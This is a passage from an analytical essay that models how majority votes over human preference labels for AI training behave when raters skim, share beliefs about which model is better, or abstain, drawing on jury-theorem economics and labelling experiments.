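Accuracy peaks at five raters and then declines. The group of 101 has about 14 careful readers on average, nearly three times as many as the group of five, but about 87 others guess. Beyond about 333 raters, a tie is too unlikely to make reading worthwhile even when nobody else reads, so everyone guesses and the majority label is no better than chance. If $c$ were fixed at 0.2, the majority label from 335 raters would be right more than 99% of the time.

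### When a little reading costs very little

In that example a rater either pays for a full reading or learns nothing. Many raters could do something in between, such as reading the opening paragraphs or checking one claim. Martinelli (2003), in *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2006, lets voters choose how much to learn. Each picks a quality $x$ between 0 and ½, votes correctly with probability $\frac12 + x$, and pays a cost $C(x)$ that rises ever more steeply. All the undecided voters want the same thing, and a right outcome is worth $r$ to each. Leaving aside voters whose minds are made up, $2n+1$ voters settle on the $x$ that satisfies

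$$\binom{2n}{n}\left(\frac14 - x^2\right)^n r = C'(x)$$

The left side is the chance of a tie multiplied by the value of the right outcome, and the right side is the cost of learning slightly more. As the electorate grows, the chance of a tie goes to zero, and so does $x$. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that voters would therefore stay ignorant and that elections would fail to reflect their interests. Martinelli agrees that individual voters learn very little but finds that the majority can still be right, because a very large number of slightly informed votes may together carry enough information.

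The majority's accuracy depends on the marginal cost of the first bit of information. If that cost is positive, $C'(0) > 0$, everyone in a large enough electorate stops learning and the majority is right half the time. If it is zero, $C'(0) = 0$, the outcome depends on how quickly marginal cost then rises. The chance of a tie falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the marginal cost that voters are willing to bear falls at least that fast. When $C(x) = x^2$, marginal cost is proportional to each voter's edge $x$, so $x$ also shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The voters' combined edge then grows only as fast as the noise in their votes. With $r = 1$, the majority's accuracy levels off at about 74%.

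When $C(x) = x^3$, acquiring a little information takes even less effort. As the electorate grows, voters reduce their effort more slowly, and the majority's accuracy approaches 100%. With $r = 1$ again, each of 101 voters is right 58.2% of the time and the majority is wrong 4.7% of the time. With 1,001 voters, each is right only 53.2% of the time, but the majority's error rate falls to 2.0%. The 101-voter case closely resembles a group of about 100 raters with $c = 0.2$, so it makes little difference to the majority whether a fifth of the raters read properly or all of them read a little. Yet in both of Martinelli's examples, a voter deciding alone would acquire perfect information and so do better than either electorate.

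*The Condorcet Jury Theorem with Information Acquisition* (2021) seems to reach a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, people receive a signal that can take any value instead of just A or B, and accuracy approaches 100% whenever the first bit of information costs almost nothing, however the cost rises after that. The paper attributes the difference to the coarseness of Martinelli's signals, but much of it seems to come from measuring information in different units. The 2021 model bases the cost of information on its statistical precision, and at low precision the voter's edge $x$ grows with the square root of precision. A cost proportional to precision is therefore proportional to $x^2$, the case in which the majority's accuracy in Martinelli's model also fails to approach 100%.

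The effort raters need to learn anything useful probably varies with the pair. If one answer is gibberish or ignores the question, a two-second look is informative. If two fluent answers differ in one date near the end, a rater learns nothing about that difference until they reach the date and look it up, so the effort required is close to fixed. Large groups of raters who care about the result might therefore do well on the first kind of pair and badly on the second, where developers need human judgement more.

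A large group can sometimes vote reliably even when becoming informed has a fixed cost. In a later paper, Martinelli gave voters different fixed costs and did not let them abstain. According to the summary in *A Resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Koriyama and Szentes, 2007), nobody in a large electorate learns anything if every voter's cost is above some positive minimum. But if some voters have costs arbitrarily close to zero, the probability that the majority is right can still approach one. Among raters, the people with costs near zero would be those who enjoy checking answers or need the answer anyway.

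### How many raters, and how large a majority

If people read less in large groups because reading takes a fixed effort, a developer might do better with a small panel. Koriyama and Szentes find that the best committee size is limited when each member decides whether to buy a signal at a fixed price. They also find that making the committee too large does little harm, because a committee of any larger size still does better than one with two members fewer than the best size.

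That reassurance does not apply to majority labels. In the second table the best size is five, but three raters, two fewer than the best, are right 97.2% of the time, compared with 86.5% for 101 raters. Part of the reason is that Koriyama and Szentes assume that members pool what they have learned and make the best decision from it, so a member who learned nothing adds no noise, whereas a rater who learned nothing but has to choose A or B does. Their proof also needs the value of each extra signal to fall off in a particular way, and they show that signals with only two values don't meet this condition.

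Gerardi and Yariv (2004), in *Committee Design in the Presence of Communication*, find that the best panel size can rise or fall as members' signals become more accurate. Greater accuracy makes each member's reading more valuable, but it also makes the other members more likely to get the answer right without it.

A developer can also change how many votes it takes to win. Suppose a company keeps its current model's style of answer, A, unless raters agree strongly on the new style, B. *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) shows that requiring near-unanimity to overturn the status quo can be the best rule only if each person's information is accurate enough. When B is better, five careful readers with $q = 0.9$ all choose it 59% of the time. If each rater has only a one-in-five chance of reading carefully and otherwise guesses, all five choose B 6.6% of the time, so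 a company that requires unanimity keeps the worse style in more than nine cases out of ten. Persico's result also accounts for the rule's effect on whether people bother to inform themselves.

Payments can motivate raters to read even when a single vote is unlikely to decide the outcome. *Appointed learning for the common good* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2022) adds payments to Martinelli's model. Nobody can check who was right, so each committee member's payment depends only on the margin of the vote. If members can learn the answer for certain with finite effort, a large enough bonus for unanimity makes it worthwhile for all of them to do so. Three members are then enough, and any more would only duplicate the work. One member is too few, because a single vote is always unanimous and would earn the bonus even if the member hadn't learned the answer.

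Among three raters who care only about money, such a bonus for unanimity can sustain guessing just as well as reading. If two of them read, the vote is unanimous 73% of the time when the third also reads and 41% of the time when the third guesses, so a bonus of $2.74 each would cover the extra $0.875 of effort. But if two of them guess, the chance of unanimity is 25% whether or not the third reads, so the bonus gives the third no reason to read. Gersbach and colleagues avoid this problem because their members also care about the outcome and can learn a little with almost no effort, although they still find cases where a bonus leaves a second, less informed equilibrium.

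They also assume that members vote according to what they have learned, which rules out their all choosing the same answer without reading. Three raters who always choose the longer answer would collect the bonus every time. Gersbach and colleagues argue that anonymity makes collusion difficult, but raters can all choose the longer answer without talking to each other. Kleros, an online service for settling disputes, has a similar weakness because it rewards jurors who vote with the majority.

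### Paid raters and volunteers

In all these models of pivotality, people want the group to choose correctly, but paid raters seldom have much reason to. They rarely hear what happened to their labels, may not know how many others judged the same pair, and may never use the model. Karger and colleagues note that most buyers of crowd work pay everyone regardless of their answers, partly because the right answer may never be known. For such a rater, $r$ is close to zero, and so is the value of being pivotal, whether the group has three members or 1,000.

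This removes the free-riding problem, but only because these raters were never reading to affect the outcome, so they have no reason to read less when the developer adds more raters. Their $c$ depends on pay, checks, fatigue and conscience, not on group size. The first table is therefore the better guide. Extra labels do help, but the number needed grows as $1/c^2$. The second table would apply to paid raters only if the developer tied their pay to the result of the vote.

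Volunteers who use the model may care more, but they also have a reason to free ride, since they share any improvement with every other user. Their labels often go into a reward model without any vote on the pair, so there is no tie to break, and each label moves the fitted scores slightly. When 1,000 labels on similar pairs are about evenly split, switching one changes the Bradley–Terry score gap by about 0.004. With 10,000 labels, the change is about 0.0004. A volunteer's influence is therefore never zero, but it shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of labels, which is faster than the chance of a tie shrinks when everyone guesses.

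Few volunteers will work any of this out. Martinelli suggests that voters may enjoy overestimating how much their vote counts, and may inform themselves more as a result. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Meir and Ghalme, 2025) models voters who judge their influence by a rule of thumb, although the burden in the model is taking part, not reading. *Ethical Voters and Costly Information Acquisition* (Feddersen and Sandroni, 2006) explains the effort by a sense of duty. Someone who reads from duty has little reason to stop because the group is large, so careful reading among volunteers probably declines more slowly than the second table implies. A developer could test this by telling some users that four other people will judge the same pair and others that 1,000 will, then comparing how often each group catches a planted error.

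## Majority votes when skimmers share a belief about which model is better

If most skimmers believe that model A is better, perhaps because it led a leaderboard last month, their votes no longer cancel out, and the careful readers have to outvote them.

### How many careful readers it takes

Let skimmers choose output A with probability $s$, whichever output is better. Careful readers still pick the better one with probability $q$. The chance that a rater votes for the better output is then

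$$p_A = cq + (1-c)s \;\text{ when A is better}, \qquad p_B = cq + (1-c)(1-s) \;\text{ when B is better}$$

At $s = \frac12$ the two are equal, and the skimmers are guessing at random, as in the previous section. If $s$ is higher, $p_A$ is above one half however few raters read. But $p_B$ is above one half only if

$$c > \frac{s-\frac12}{s+q-1}$$

With $q = 0.9$, careful readers must make up more than 33% of raters if $s = 0.7$, and more than 56% if every skimmer chooses A. In the second case the condition simplifies to $cq > \frac12$, so the careful readers who label the pair correctly must outnumber all the other raters combined.

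The table shows what happens to a majority of five when only one rater in five reads, so that $c = 0.2$.

| Skimmers who choose A ($s$) | Careful share needed | Majority right when A is better | Majority right when B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | any | 64.7% | 64.7% |
| 60% | 20% | 78.0% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 33% | 88.6% | 35.3% |
| 80% | 43% | 95.6% | 22.0% |
| 90% | 50% | 99.1% | 11.4% |
| 100% | 56% | 99.99% | 4.4% |

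Five careful readers would be right 99.1% of the time in both cases. If only one rater in five reads carefully, a 60–40 lean toward A among the skimmers cancels the readers' contribution when B is better. With a stronger lean, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. If every skimmer chooses A, a majority of 25 raters picks B in about one of every 8,000 pairs where B is better.

The effect of skimmers' beliefs depends on how many more of them favor one model than the other, so strong opinions do little harm when they are evenly divided. If 40% of skimmers believe model A is better, 20% believe model B is better and the rest guess, $s$ is 0.6.

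As in the earlier example of the famous model, the votes remain informative even in the bottom row, where A gets 98% of them when A is better and 82% when B is better. A developer who knew how strongly the skimmers favored A could correct for it.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Ignorance and bias in collective decisions*, Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues (2017) found that many people voted on a hunch. Committees of three or seven people in Mexico City chose between two options that were equally likely to be correct. Each member could buy a private clue, at a price that varied by person, and then vote or abstain. A correct decision paid every member the same amount. In theory, under majority rule, members who do not buy a clue should abstain and leave the choice to those who did. Many voted anyway, and the people who did this most often were also the least likely to buy clues.

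To explain the behaviour, the researchers fitted a model in which some people start out believing, without evidence, that one option is more likely. They estimated that share at about 40% in three of the four versions of the experiment, with random mistakes a further 20–25% of the time. In their model, half of the biased people lean towards each option, so their hunches cancel out, as guesses do. A shared belief is more damaging. If five raters each have a 60% chance of reading carefully and a 40% chance of voting on a hunch, the majority is right 89% of the time when the hunches split evenly. When the hunches all favour A but B is better, the majority is right only 57.5% of the time.

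### When a skimmer should ignore the evidence

Most skimmers see something of the answers, if only their length or tone. Say that this cue points to the better output with probability $a$, and that A is better in a share $\pi$ of pairs. A skimmer who knows both numbers and wants to be right as often as possible can work out what to do when the cue points to B. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{A better} \mid \text{cue points to B}) = \frac{\pi(1-a)}{\pi(1-a) + (1-\pi)a}$$

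This is above one half exactly when $\pi > a$. If the prior exceeds the cue's accuracy, the skimmer should choose A regardless of the cue, and the label then carries no information about the cue.

A small change in the prior can therefore cause a large change in the labels. Suppose the cue is right 65% of the time. With a prior of 0.6 that A is better, a cue favouring B lowers A's chance of being better to 45%, so the skimmer follows the cue. With a prior of 0.7, A still has a 56% chance, so the skimmer ignores the cue.

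In the first case skimmers are right 65% of the time, whichever output is better. If one rater in five reads carefully, a single label is right 70% of the time and a majority of five 83.7%. In the second case all the skimmers ignore a weak cue and choose A, which makes each of them more accurate. A single label is then right 74% of the time on average, but the majority's average accuracy falls to 71.3%. A developer who always chose A, without asking anyone, would be right 70% of the time, so the majority vote adds only 1.3 percentage points.

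The 83.7% figure depends on each skimmer forming a separate impression. If they all react to the same feature, such as the longer answer, they are all right 65% of the time and all wrong the other 35%. The majority of five is then right only 66.5% of the time, which is worse on average than when everyone votes for A. Separate impressions are worth preserving, but replacing a shared belief about which model is better with a shared shortcut may not make the majority more accurate.

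A skimmer who cared only about the majority's choice would instead consider only the cases in which their vote decides the result. If the other skimmers all choose A, the other four raters can split two–two only if two careful readers chose B. Such a tie is about 57 times as likely when B is better as when A is. Even with a prior of 0.7 in favour of A, B is better in 96% of these ties, so the skimmer should vote for B, against their own belief. Few raters are likely to think this through. Elbittar and colleagues cite experimental work suggesting that people find it particularly hard to reason from the assumption that their vote is decisive.

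### Why average accuracy hides the loss

The majority is right on 99.99% of the pairs where A is better, but on only 4.4% of the pairs where B is better. The average is still 71.3% because A is better in 70% of pairs. If A were better in 90% of pairs, the same five raters would be right 90.4% of the time on average, but they would still recognise a better B only 4.4% of the time.

A developer who checks labels against a random sample of pairs with known winners would see only the average accuracy. Yet the pairs where B is better are often the reason for collecting labels, because they show where a new model outperforms an old one or where the usually weaker model has produced something worth learning from. The developer can instead measure accuracy separately for pairs where A is better and pairs where B is better. Averaging the two figures with equal weight gives 52.2% here, barely above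 the 50% expected from random guessing.

People who label rare events face the same problem. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) first reanalysed an experiment in which students judged whether images of white blood cells were cancerous. The students knew the proportion of cancerous cells in each block of images. When it was 10%, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Majorities of three, five and seven missed more, as expected when the individual error rate is above the one-half threshold. When the proportion was 25%, individuals missed less than half of the cancerous cells, and larger groups missed fewer.

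Someone trying to maximise correct answers would also miss many of the rare cells. With 90% of cells healthy, a student following the cue-against-prior rule would disregard any suspicion less than 90% reliable. The students did not go that far, or they would have missed more. But a missed cancer does more harm than a false alarm, so the rule that gives the fewest errors is the wrong one for a hospital.

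The second part of the paper is a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Epping and colleagues assigned 290 participants to four versions of the same contest. A third of the images in the contest had known answers, and participants got immediate feedback on them. These were mixed in with the images that needed labels, 20% of which were cancerous in every version. The researchers varied whether 20% or 50% of the feedback images were cancerous, and whether participants answered yes or no or gave a probability.

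When 20% of the cells in the feedback were cancerous and raters answered yes or no, individuals missed around 35–40% of cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10–15% of healthy ones. A majority vote of nine raters still missed 28% of cancerous cells. If the nine had made errors independently, with the same miss rate on every image, the majority would have missed between 17% and 27%. An image classifier trained on the majority labels missed 24%. Balanced feedback reduced misses and increased false alarms for both individuals and majorities, even though the images to be labeled were the same.

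The feedback probably changed what participants expected to see. It also changed their incentives, because the prizes depended on scores for the feedback images. Leaning towards "no" raised a contestant's score when 80% of those images were healthy, but not when half were. The experiment does not separate the two effects. Either way, a company could accidentally give its raters a shared bias. If model A wins nearly all the practice comparisons used to train new raters, they may learn to choose A.

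### Correlated errors

In the example where all skimmers choose A, raters vote independently once it is settled which output is better. Across a whole set of pairs, however, their errors bunch together, because nearly all of them fall on the pairs where B is better. Statisticians often express the cost of such bunching as an effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between two raters' errors. With $c = 0.2$ and A better in 70% of pairs, $\rho$ is about 0.70. Five raters are then worth about 1.3 independent ones, and no number of raters would be worth more than 1.43.

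Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the same thing in a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their majority vote with the majority vote of 100 human annotators. Given each judge's error rates and the difficulty of the items, the majority vote of independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

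Effective votes measure how much judgements overlap but don't identify the cause. Raters might make the same errors because they share a belief, because they use the same cue, or because some pairs are misleading to everyone, and these causes have different remedies.

A shared bias can also distort a majority vote when raters' judgements on a given pair are uncorrelated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that distressing work could change what raters reward, perhaps towards answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If such effects vary independently around a stable judgement, they average out as noise. If the same kind of stress is common for a long time and pushes judgements one way, the shift survives aggregation, even when each rater's state is independent of the others'. The mathematics is sound, but the premise that stress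 shifts judgements in this way is a hypothesis, and the paper proposes ways to test it without reporting a test.

### When less consistent raters do better

Skimmers with a strong prior always choose the answer they think is more likely, so their labels don't reflect the cues they pick up. If they chose less consistently, some of that information would reach the labels. Huang, Xia and Kong (2026) prove in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* that a group of people who choose less consistently can outperform a group of perfectly rational ones.

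Quantal response is a model of imperfect choice in which people make more mistakes when the options look close. Applied to two outputs, it gives the probability of choosing A as

$$P(\text{choose A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\lambda v}}$$

Here $v$ is the rater's probability that A is better minus their probability that B is better. The parameter $\lambda$ measures the rater's rationality. When $\lambda$ is zero, the rater chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows, the probability that they choose the option that seems better to them approaches 1.

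Huang and colleagues illustrate the result with advisers who recommend buying or selling a stock. Each adviser sees one of two signals, both of which favour selling, though one does so only weakly. A right call scores 1 and a wrong one −1. A rational adviser always says "sell" and averages 0.50, while an erratic adviser with $\lambda = 2.5$ averages 0.43. Adding rational advisers doesn't improve the score, since they all give the same advice. A team of erratic advisers reaches 0.51 if someone combines their advice perfectly, because they recommend buying more often after the weak signal.

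The gain can be larger for raters. If the skimmers with a prior of 0.7 and a cue that is right 65% of the time have the same $\lambda$ of 2.5, they choose A 96% of the time when the cue points to A and 64% when it points to B. With one careful reader in five, the average accuracy of a single label drops from 74% to 71%, but the accuracy of a majority of five rises from 71.3% to 76.9%. When B is better, the majority picks B 28% of the time instead of 4.4%, so it is still wrong on most of those pairs.

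Inconsistency helps the average here because it depends on the cue. If the skimmers ignored the cue and tossed coins, the majority would be right 64.7% of the time. By the theorem, for any group of three or more, there is some arrangement of signals in which a majority of erratic people beats even the best way of combining rational ones. This is not necessarily the usual case. The theorem also assumes that people's signals are independent given which option is right, so it doesn't cover raters who all react to the same feature.

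A second part of the theorem concerns a developer who does not know how good the signals are and might want the rule with the smallest worst-case shortfall from what a fully informed person could achieve. Huang and colleagues show that majority voting is that rule if raters are erratic enough, and how erratic they must be depends on the size of the group. They tested the idea on language models, whose randomness users can adjust through a setting called temperature. In groups of three or five, moderately random answers gave better majorities than deterministic ones, both on simple inference tasks and on multiple-choice mathematics. Nobody seems to have run a similar test with human raters, whose randomness is harder to set.

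### How raters come to share a belief

Raters might get a shared belief from news, their own use of the models or the task instructions. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tried to create one with a single video. They recruited 259 people to help train a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive safely and overtake a slower vehicle. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving along the same route, but in one the car drove faster and left less room for error.

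People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the safe drive ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious one than the person who saw the safe drive. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

The researchers dropped 113 participants, mostly or entirely for failing quality checks, then removed eight more at random to leave 46 in each group. They also analysed only answers given with extremely high confidence. If the videos affected how confident people felt, or who passed the checks, this filtering could have contributed to the difference. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that a shared experience can bias many raters' labels at once. It is also indirect evidence about rival models,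 because both clips in each pair showed the same car.

Dandekar and colleagues do not regard the tilt as an error, because a rater ought to consider what the car will be able to do after training. A fast route beside a cliff is better than a slow one inland only if the car can follow it accurately. They want the rater's belief about the agent to be accurate, and in three of four simulated cases the trained agent did best when the labels were based on an accurate belief about how often it would make random moves. This argument applies when the value of a choice depends on the agent's later behaviour. It is weaker when a rater compares two finished answers to a factual question, because everything needed to judge them is on the screen or can be looked up.

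Raters can also learn what other raters think. Morton, Piovesan and Tyran (2019), in *The dark side of the vote*, had people vote in groups of five, in some cases after seeing how an earlier group had voted on the same question. Majorities beat individuals on questions that most people tended to get right, and seeing the earlier votes helped. When most people were wrong, majorities did worse than individuals, and seeing the earlier votes could make them worse still. The paper quotes Condorcet, who wrote that if voters do worse than chance, prejudice must be the reason.

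Following the earlier group can be rational. If each person's own signal is equally reliable and right more often than not, a voter should abandon theirs once the earlier group favoured the other option by more than one vote, as in a four-to-one split. Public leaderboards rank models from thousands of votes, so by this logic a visible lead would outweigh almost anything a rater notices at a glance. But if raters then mostly repeat the leaderboard, their votes add little evidence about the models and could sustain a mistaken lead.

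Morton and colleagues also told voters how successful earlier groups had been, without revealing what those groups chose. People who learn that similar groups mostly got a question wrong ought to distrust their own first answer and switch, but this information had no clear effect in the experiment. Warning raters that they tend to overrate a famous model might work no better.

### Hiding the names and shuffling the order

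Public arenas, where users vote on pairs of answers, hide the models' names until after the vote. If skimmers cannot tell which answer came from model A, they cannot act on their belief that A is better, so they guess or follow some other cue.

Suppose instead that skimmers recognise A's answer with probability $r$ and always vote for whichever answer they take to be A's. Then $s = r$, and the earlier table applies. If one reader in five is careful and B is better, the majority picks A when skimmers recognise its answer slightly more than 60% of the time. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) finds that software can often identify an anonymous model from its text, with over 80% precision for models whose parameters are public and above chance for others. People are probably worse at this, though frequent users may know a model's usual phrases and formatting well enough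 to recognise it more than 60% of the time.

Blinding can lower the majority's average accuracy if the skimmers' belief was accurate. In the example where A is better in 70% of pairs, the average falls from 71.3% to 64.7% if blinded skimmers guess, while accuracy on the pairs where B is better rises from 4.4% to 64.7%. A developer who judged blinding by the average would reject it, even though it makes the majority more likely to be right than wrong whichever model is better. If the blinded skimmers instead relied on independent impressions that were each 65% accurate, the average would rise to 83.7%.

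Shuffling the order of the two answers corrects for a preference for one side of the screen only if each rater gets a separate shuffle. Suppose all skimmers choose the answer on the left. With separate shuffles, their votes split evenly between the two answers on average, and a majority vote of five raters, of whom one on average reads carefully, is correct 64.7% of the time. If every rater sees the same shuffled order, all the skimmers vote for the same answer. The majority is then almost always correct when the better answer is on the left, but only 4.4% of the time when it is on the right, which averages to 52.2%.

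Neither measure removes a belief about which kinds of answers are better. A rater who prefers long answers or answers with citations can still see which answer is longer or has citations, whatever its name or position. Raters still share such a belief, and the reward model carries it across pairs. If one model writes longer answers than the other, a belief that longer is better also restores much of the advantage that hiding the names was supposed to remove.

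Comparing two answers from the same model better limits the effect of skimmers' beliefs about models, because a high opinion of that model applies equally to both answers and gives skimmers no reason to prefer either.

### Judging one answer at a time

Many products ask users to approve or reject a single answer, for instance with a thumbs-up button. Because there is no second answer that could also benefit from a user's good opinion of the model, believing that the model is usually right always makes the user more likely to approve.

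The mathematics is the same as before, with "approve" in place of A and "reject" in place of B. If one rater in five checks the answer and the others approve it unread, a majority of five rejects a wrong answer 4.4% of the time. The prior is now the model's accuracy. A skimmer should reject an answer only on a cue that is more reliable than the model, which means more than 75% reliable when the model is right 75% of the time, and more than 95% reliable when it is right 95% of the time. As the model improves, skimmers therefore become more accurate on average but less likely to report the mistakes that remain.

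Even people who make a serious effort to check an answer may end up trusting the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each of a question's two possible answers was to be right. They then saw an answer from a version of GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of researching the question online without AI, they gave a final estimate. Half also received the same model's suggestions about what to look up.

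The model was right on 75% of the questions. Participants' final answers were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. They would have done as well or slightly better by agreeing with the model every time. Participants were on average more confident in the model's answer after their research than before it, including on the questions where the model was wrong.

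The research made participants' judgements informative, since they moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But on average they moved towards the model in both cases, much as A's vote share stays above one half in the earlier example. One participant explained an approval by writing that "more often than not, AI is correct".

Recchia and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Some of it could be sound reasoning. Suppose that 20 minutes of research exposes a wrong answer 30% of the time and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who finds nothing wrong should raise their confidence in the model from 75% to 81%, and will do so for most wrong answers too. A majority of five such people working independently would reject a wrong answer only 16% of the time. The experiment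 cannot separate this from bias, because everybody saw the model's answer before starting the research.

The questions were also unusually hard for people without training. On the questions the model got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its research suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In the careful-reader model, $q$ is the same whichever answer is right. These participants put in the effort of careful readers, but their $q$ was probably much lower when the model was wrong, which would raise the threshold for $c$ above 56%.

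The same paper offers a new explanation for an encouraging result from 2022, in which people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that on factual questions, people who answered correctly took an average of 4.5 turns, while those who answered wrongly took 5.6. They suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. The pattern does not prove this, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations. On questions about long stories, which participants had no time to read in full, the number of turns made no significant difference.

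Deferring in this way can make a person and a model more accurate together than either is alone, since the person corrects the model on familiar topics. But it limits how accurate the labels can be, because the careful share $c$ becomes the share of raters who already know the answer, which shrinks as developers ask about harder tasks. If the raters who know are right 90% of the time and the rest approve every answer, the majority accepts more wrong answers than it rejects once fewer than 56% of raters know.

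## Majority votes when raters can abstain

Skimmers do their damage by voting. If the 80% of recruits who do not read also abstain, the careful readers decide alone. A panel of five then has one vote on average and, 33% of the time, none at all. Let a coin toss settle empty panels and ties. One or two careful readers then give the right answer 90% of the time, three or four give it 97.2% of the time, and five give it 99.1% of the time. Weighting these by how often each number of readers turns up gives

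$$0.328(0.5)+0.614(0.9)+0.058(0.972)+0.0003(0.991)\approx 0.773$$

so the majority is right 77.3% of the time, whichever output is better. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the skimmers would have done with their votes.

| What the 80% do | Majority right when A is better | Majority right when B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | 99.99% | 4.4% |
| Guess | 64.7% | 64.7% |
| Follow one shared cue, right 65% of the time | 66.5% | 66.5% |
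| Abstain | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| Follow separate impressions, each right 65% of the time | 83.7% | 83.7% |

Abstention beats guessing and shared shortcuts, but it throws away information if skimmers would have formed independent impressions that are somewhat better than chance.

Most of the remaining errors come from the coin tosses. A developer who discards pairs without a winner keeps 63.5% of all pairs, and 93.0% of the remaining labels are right. Adding recruits also helps more when skimmers abstain than when they guess. A 95% chance of a right majority takes 18 recruits if skimmers abstain and about 105 if they guess. With abstention, the number of recruits needed grows roughly as $1/c$ instead of $1/c^2$, because the readers' lead no longer has to overcome random votes.

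### How many skimmers must stay out

Usually some skimmers will vote anyway. Let $t_c$ be the share of careful readers who vote and $t_s$ the share of skimmers who do, and suppose every skimmer who votes chooses A. When B is better, B can expect $c\,t_c\,q$ votes per recruit. A can expect $c\,t_c(1-q)$ from readers who make a mistake and $(1-c)\,t_s$ from skimmers. B therefore wins more often than it loses only if

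$$c\,t_c\,(2q-1) > (1-c)\,t_s$$

With $c = 0.2$, $q = 0.9$ and every careful reader voting, the left side is 0.16 and the right side is $0.8\,t_s$, so the inequality holds only if $t_s < 0.2$, meaning that more than four in five skimmers abstain. The next table shows results for panels of five recruits on either side of that threshold.

| Skimmers who vote | Majority right when A is better | Majority right when B is better |
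|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.99% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 98.3% | 24.1% |
| 20% | 90.8% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 85.3% | 62.4% |
| 0% | 77.3% | 77.3% |

If half the skimmers use an opt-out button, the majority is still wrong on three quarters of the pairs where B is better, and recruiting more people makes this worse. Fewer skimmers need to abstain if their shared prior is weaker. When they choose A with probability $s$, the right side of the condition becomes $(1-c)\,t_s(2s-1)$, so at $s = 0.7$ the condition holds if more than half of them abstain.

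The condition also depends on how often the careful readers vote. If they vote on only half the pairs, more than nine in ten skimmers must abstain for it to hold.

### The swing voter's curse

Economists have found that uninformed people have a reason to abstain even when voting is free, because their votes can make the group's decision less accurate. If one careful reader is right 90% of the time, adding a guesser lowers accuracy to 70%, because half the time the guess contradicts the reader and a coin toss settles the tie. Adding a guesser to two such readers doesn't change accuracy, because the guess matters only when the readers split, and a coin toss would have settled that tie anyway. Adding a guesser to three readers lowers accuracy from 97.2% to 91.8%.

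*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer 1995, published 1996), a paper on elections, shows that less informed voters who are otherwise indifferent between two candidates strictly prefer to abstain, even when voting is no burden. Many of these voters lean towards one candidate and would choose that candidate if they had to decide alone. But the informed voters mostly choose the better candidate, so an uninformed vote is most likely to change the result when it is wrong. The title alludes to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

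By the same reasoning, an uninformed rater should sometimes vote. Suppose a panel has one careful reader who is right 90% of the time, one skimmer who always chooses A, and a third rater who has read nothing. If the third rater abstains, the skimmer forces a tie whenever the reader chooses B, and the majority is right 95% of the time when A is better but only 45% of the time when B is. If the third rater votes for B, the two uninformed votes cancel and the reader decides, so the majority is right 90% of the time in both cases. An uninformed rater who knows that the others lean towards A should therefore vote for B, but few raters know how the others lean because they never see the rest of the panel.

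The choice is harder for a skimmer with a prior belief. Suppose A is better in 70% of pairs and a careful reader is certain to vote. The skimmer should then abstain, because a vote for A helps when the reader wrongly chooses B (7% of pairs) and hurts when the reader rightly chooses B (27%). In a panel of five with $c = 0.2$, however, there is a 41% chance that none of the other four has read anything, and in that case a vote for A is better than a coin toss. If the other non-readers abstain, one vote for A raises the majority's average accuracy from 73.8% to 78.4%, but cuts its accuracy on the pairs where B is better from 73.8% to 33.2%.

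So the curse gives skimmers a reason to abstain only if they expect careful readers to vote. On a small panel with few careful readers, even a skimmer who wants the right result and reasons correctly may vote for the favourite. The developer could remove this incentive by sending the comparison to more raters when everyone abstains, instead of tossing a coin.

### Raters who know a little

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's voters are either fully informed or not informed at all. McMurray (2013), in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, lets expertise vary continuously. Each person knows their own probability of being right, which is between 50% and 100%. Everyone wants the better option to win, and voting is free. People whose probability is below some cutoff abstain and leave the decision to those who know more.

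In a large electorate there are always many people who know more, so it might seem that everyone but the top experts should stay out. McMurray proves otherwise. As the group grows, a tied vote among better-informed people becomes stronger evidence that one's own opinion is mistaken, but only up to a point, because a difference of one or two votes means less and less in a large total. In the limit, a person should vote if

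$$\frac{q_i}{1-q_i} \ge \sqrt{\frac{v_+}{v_-}}$$

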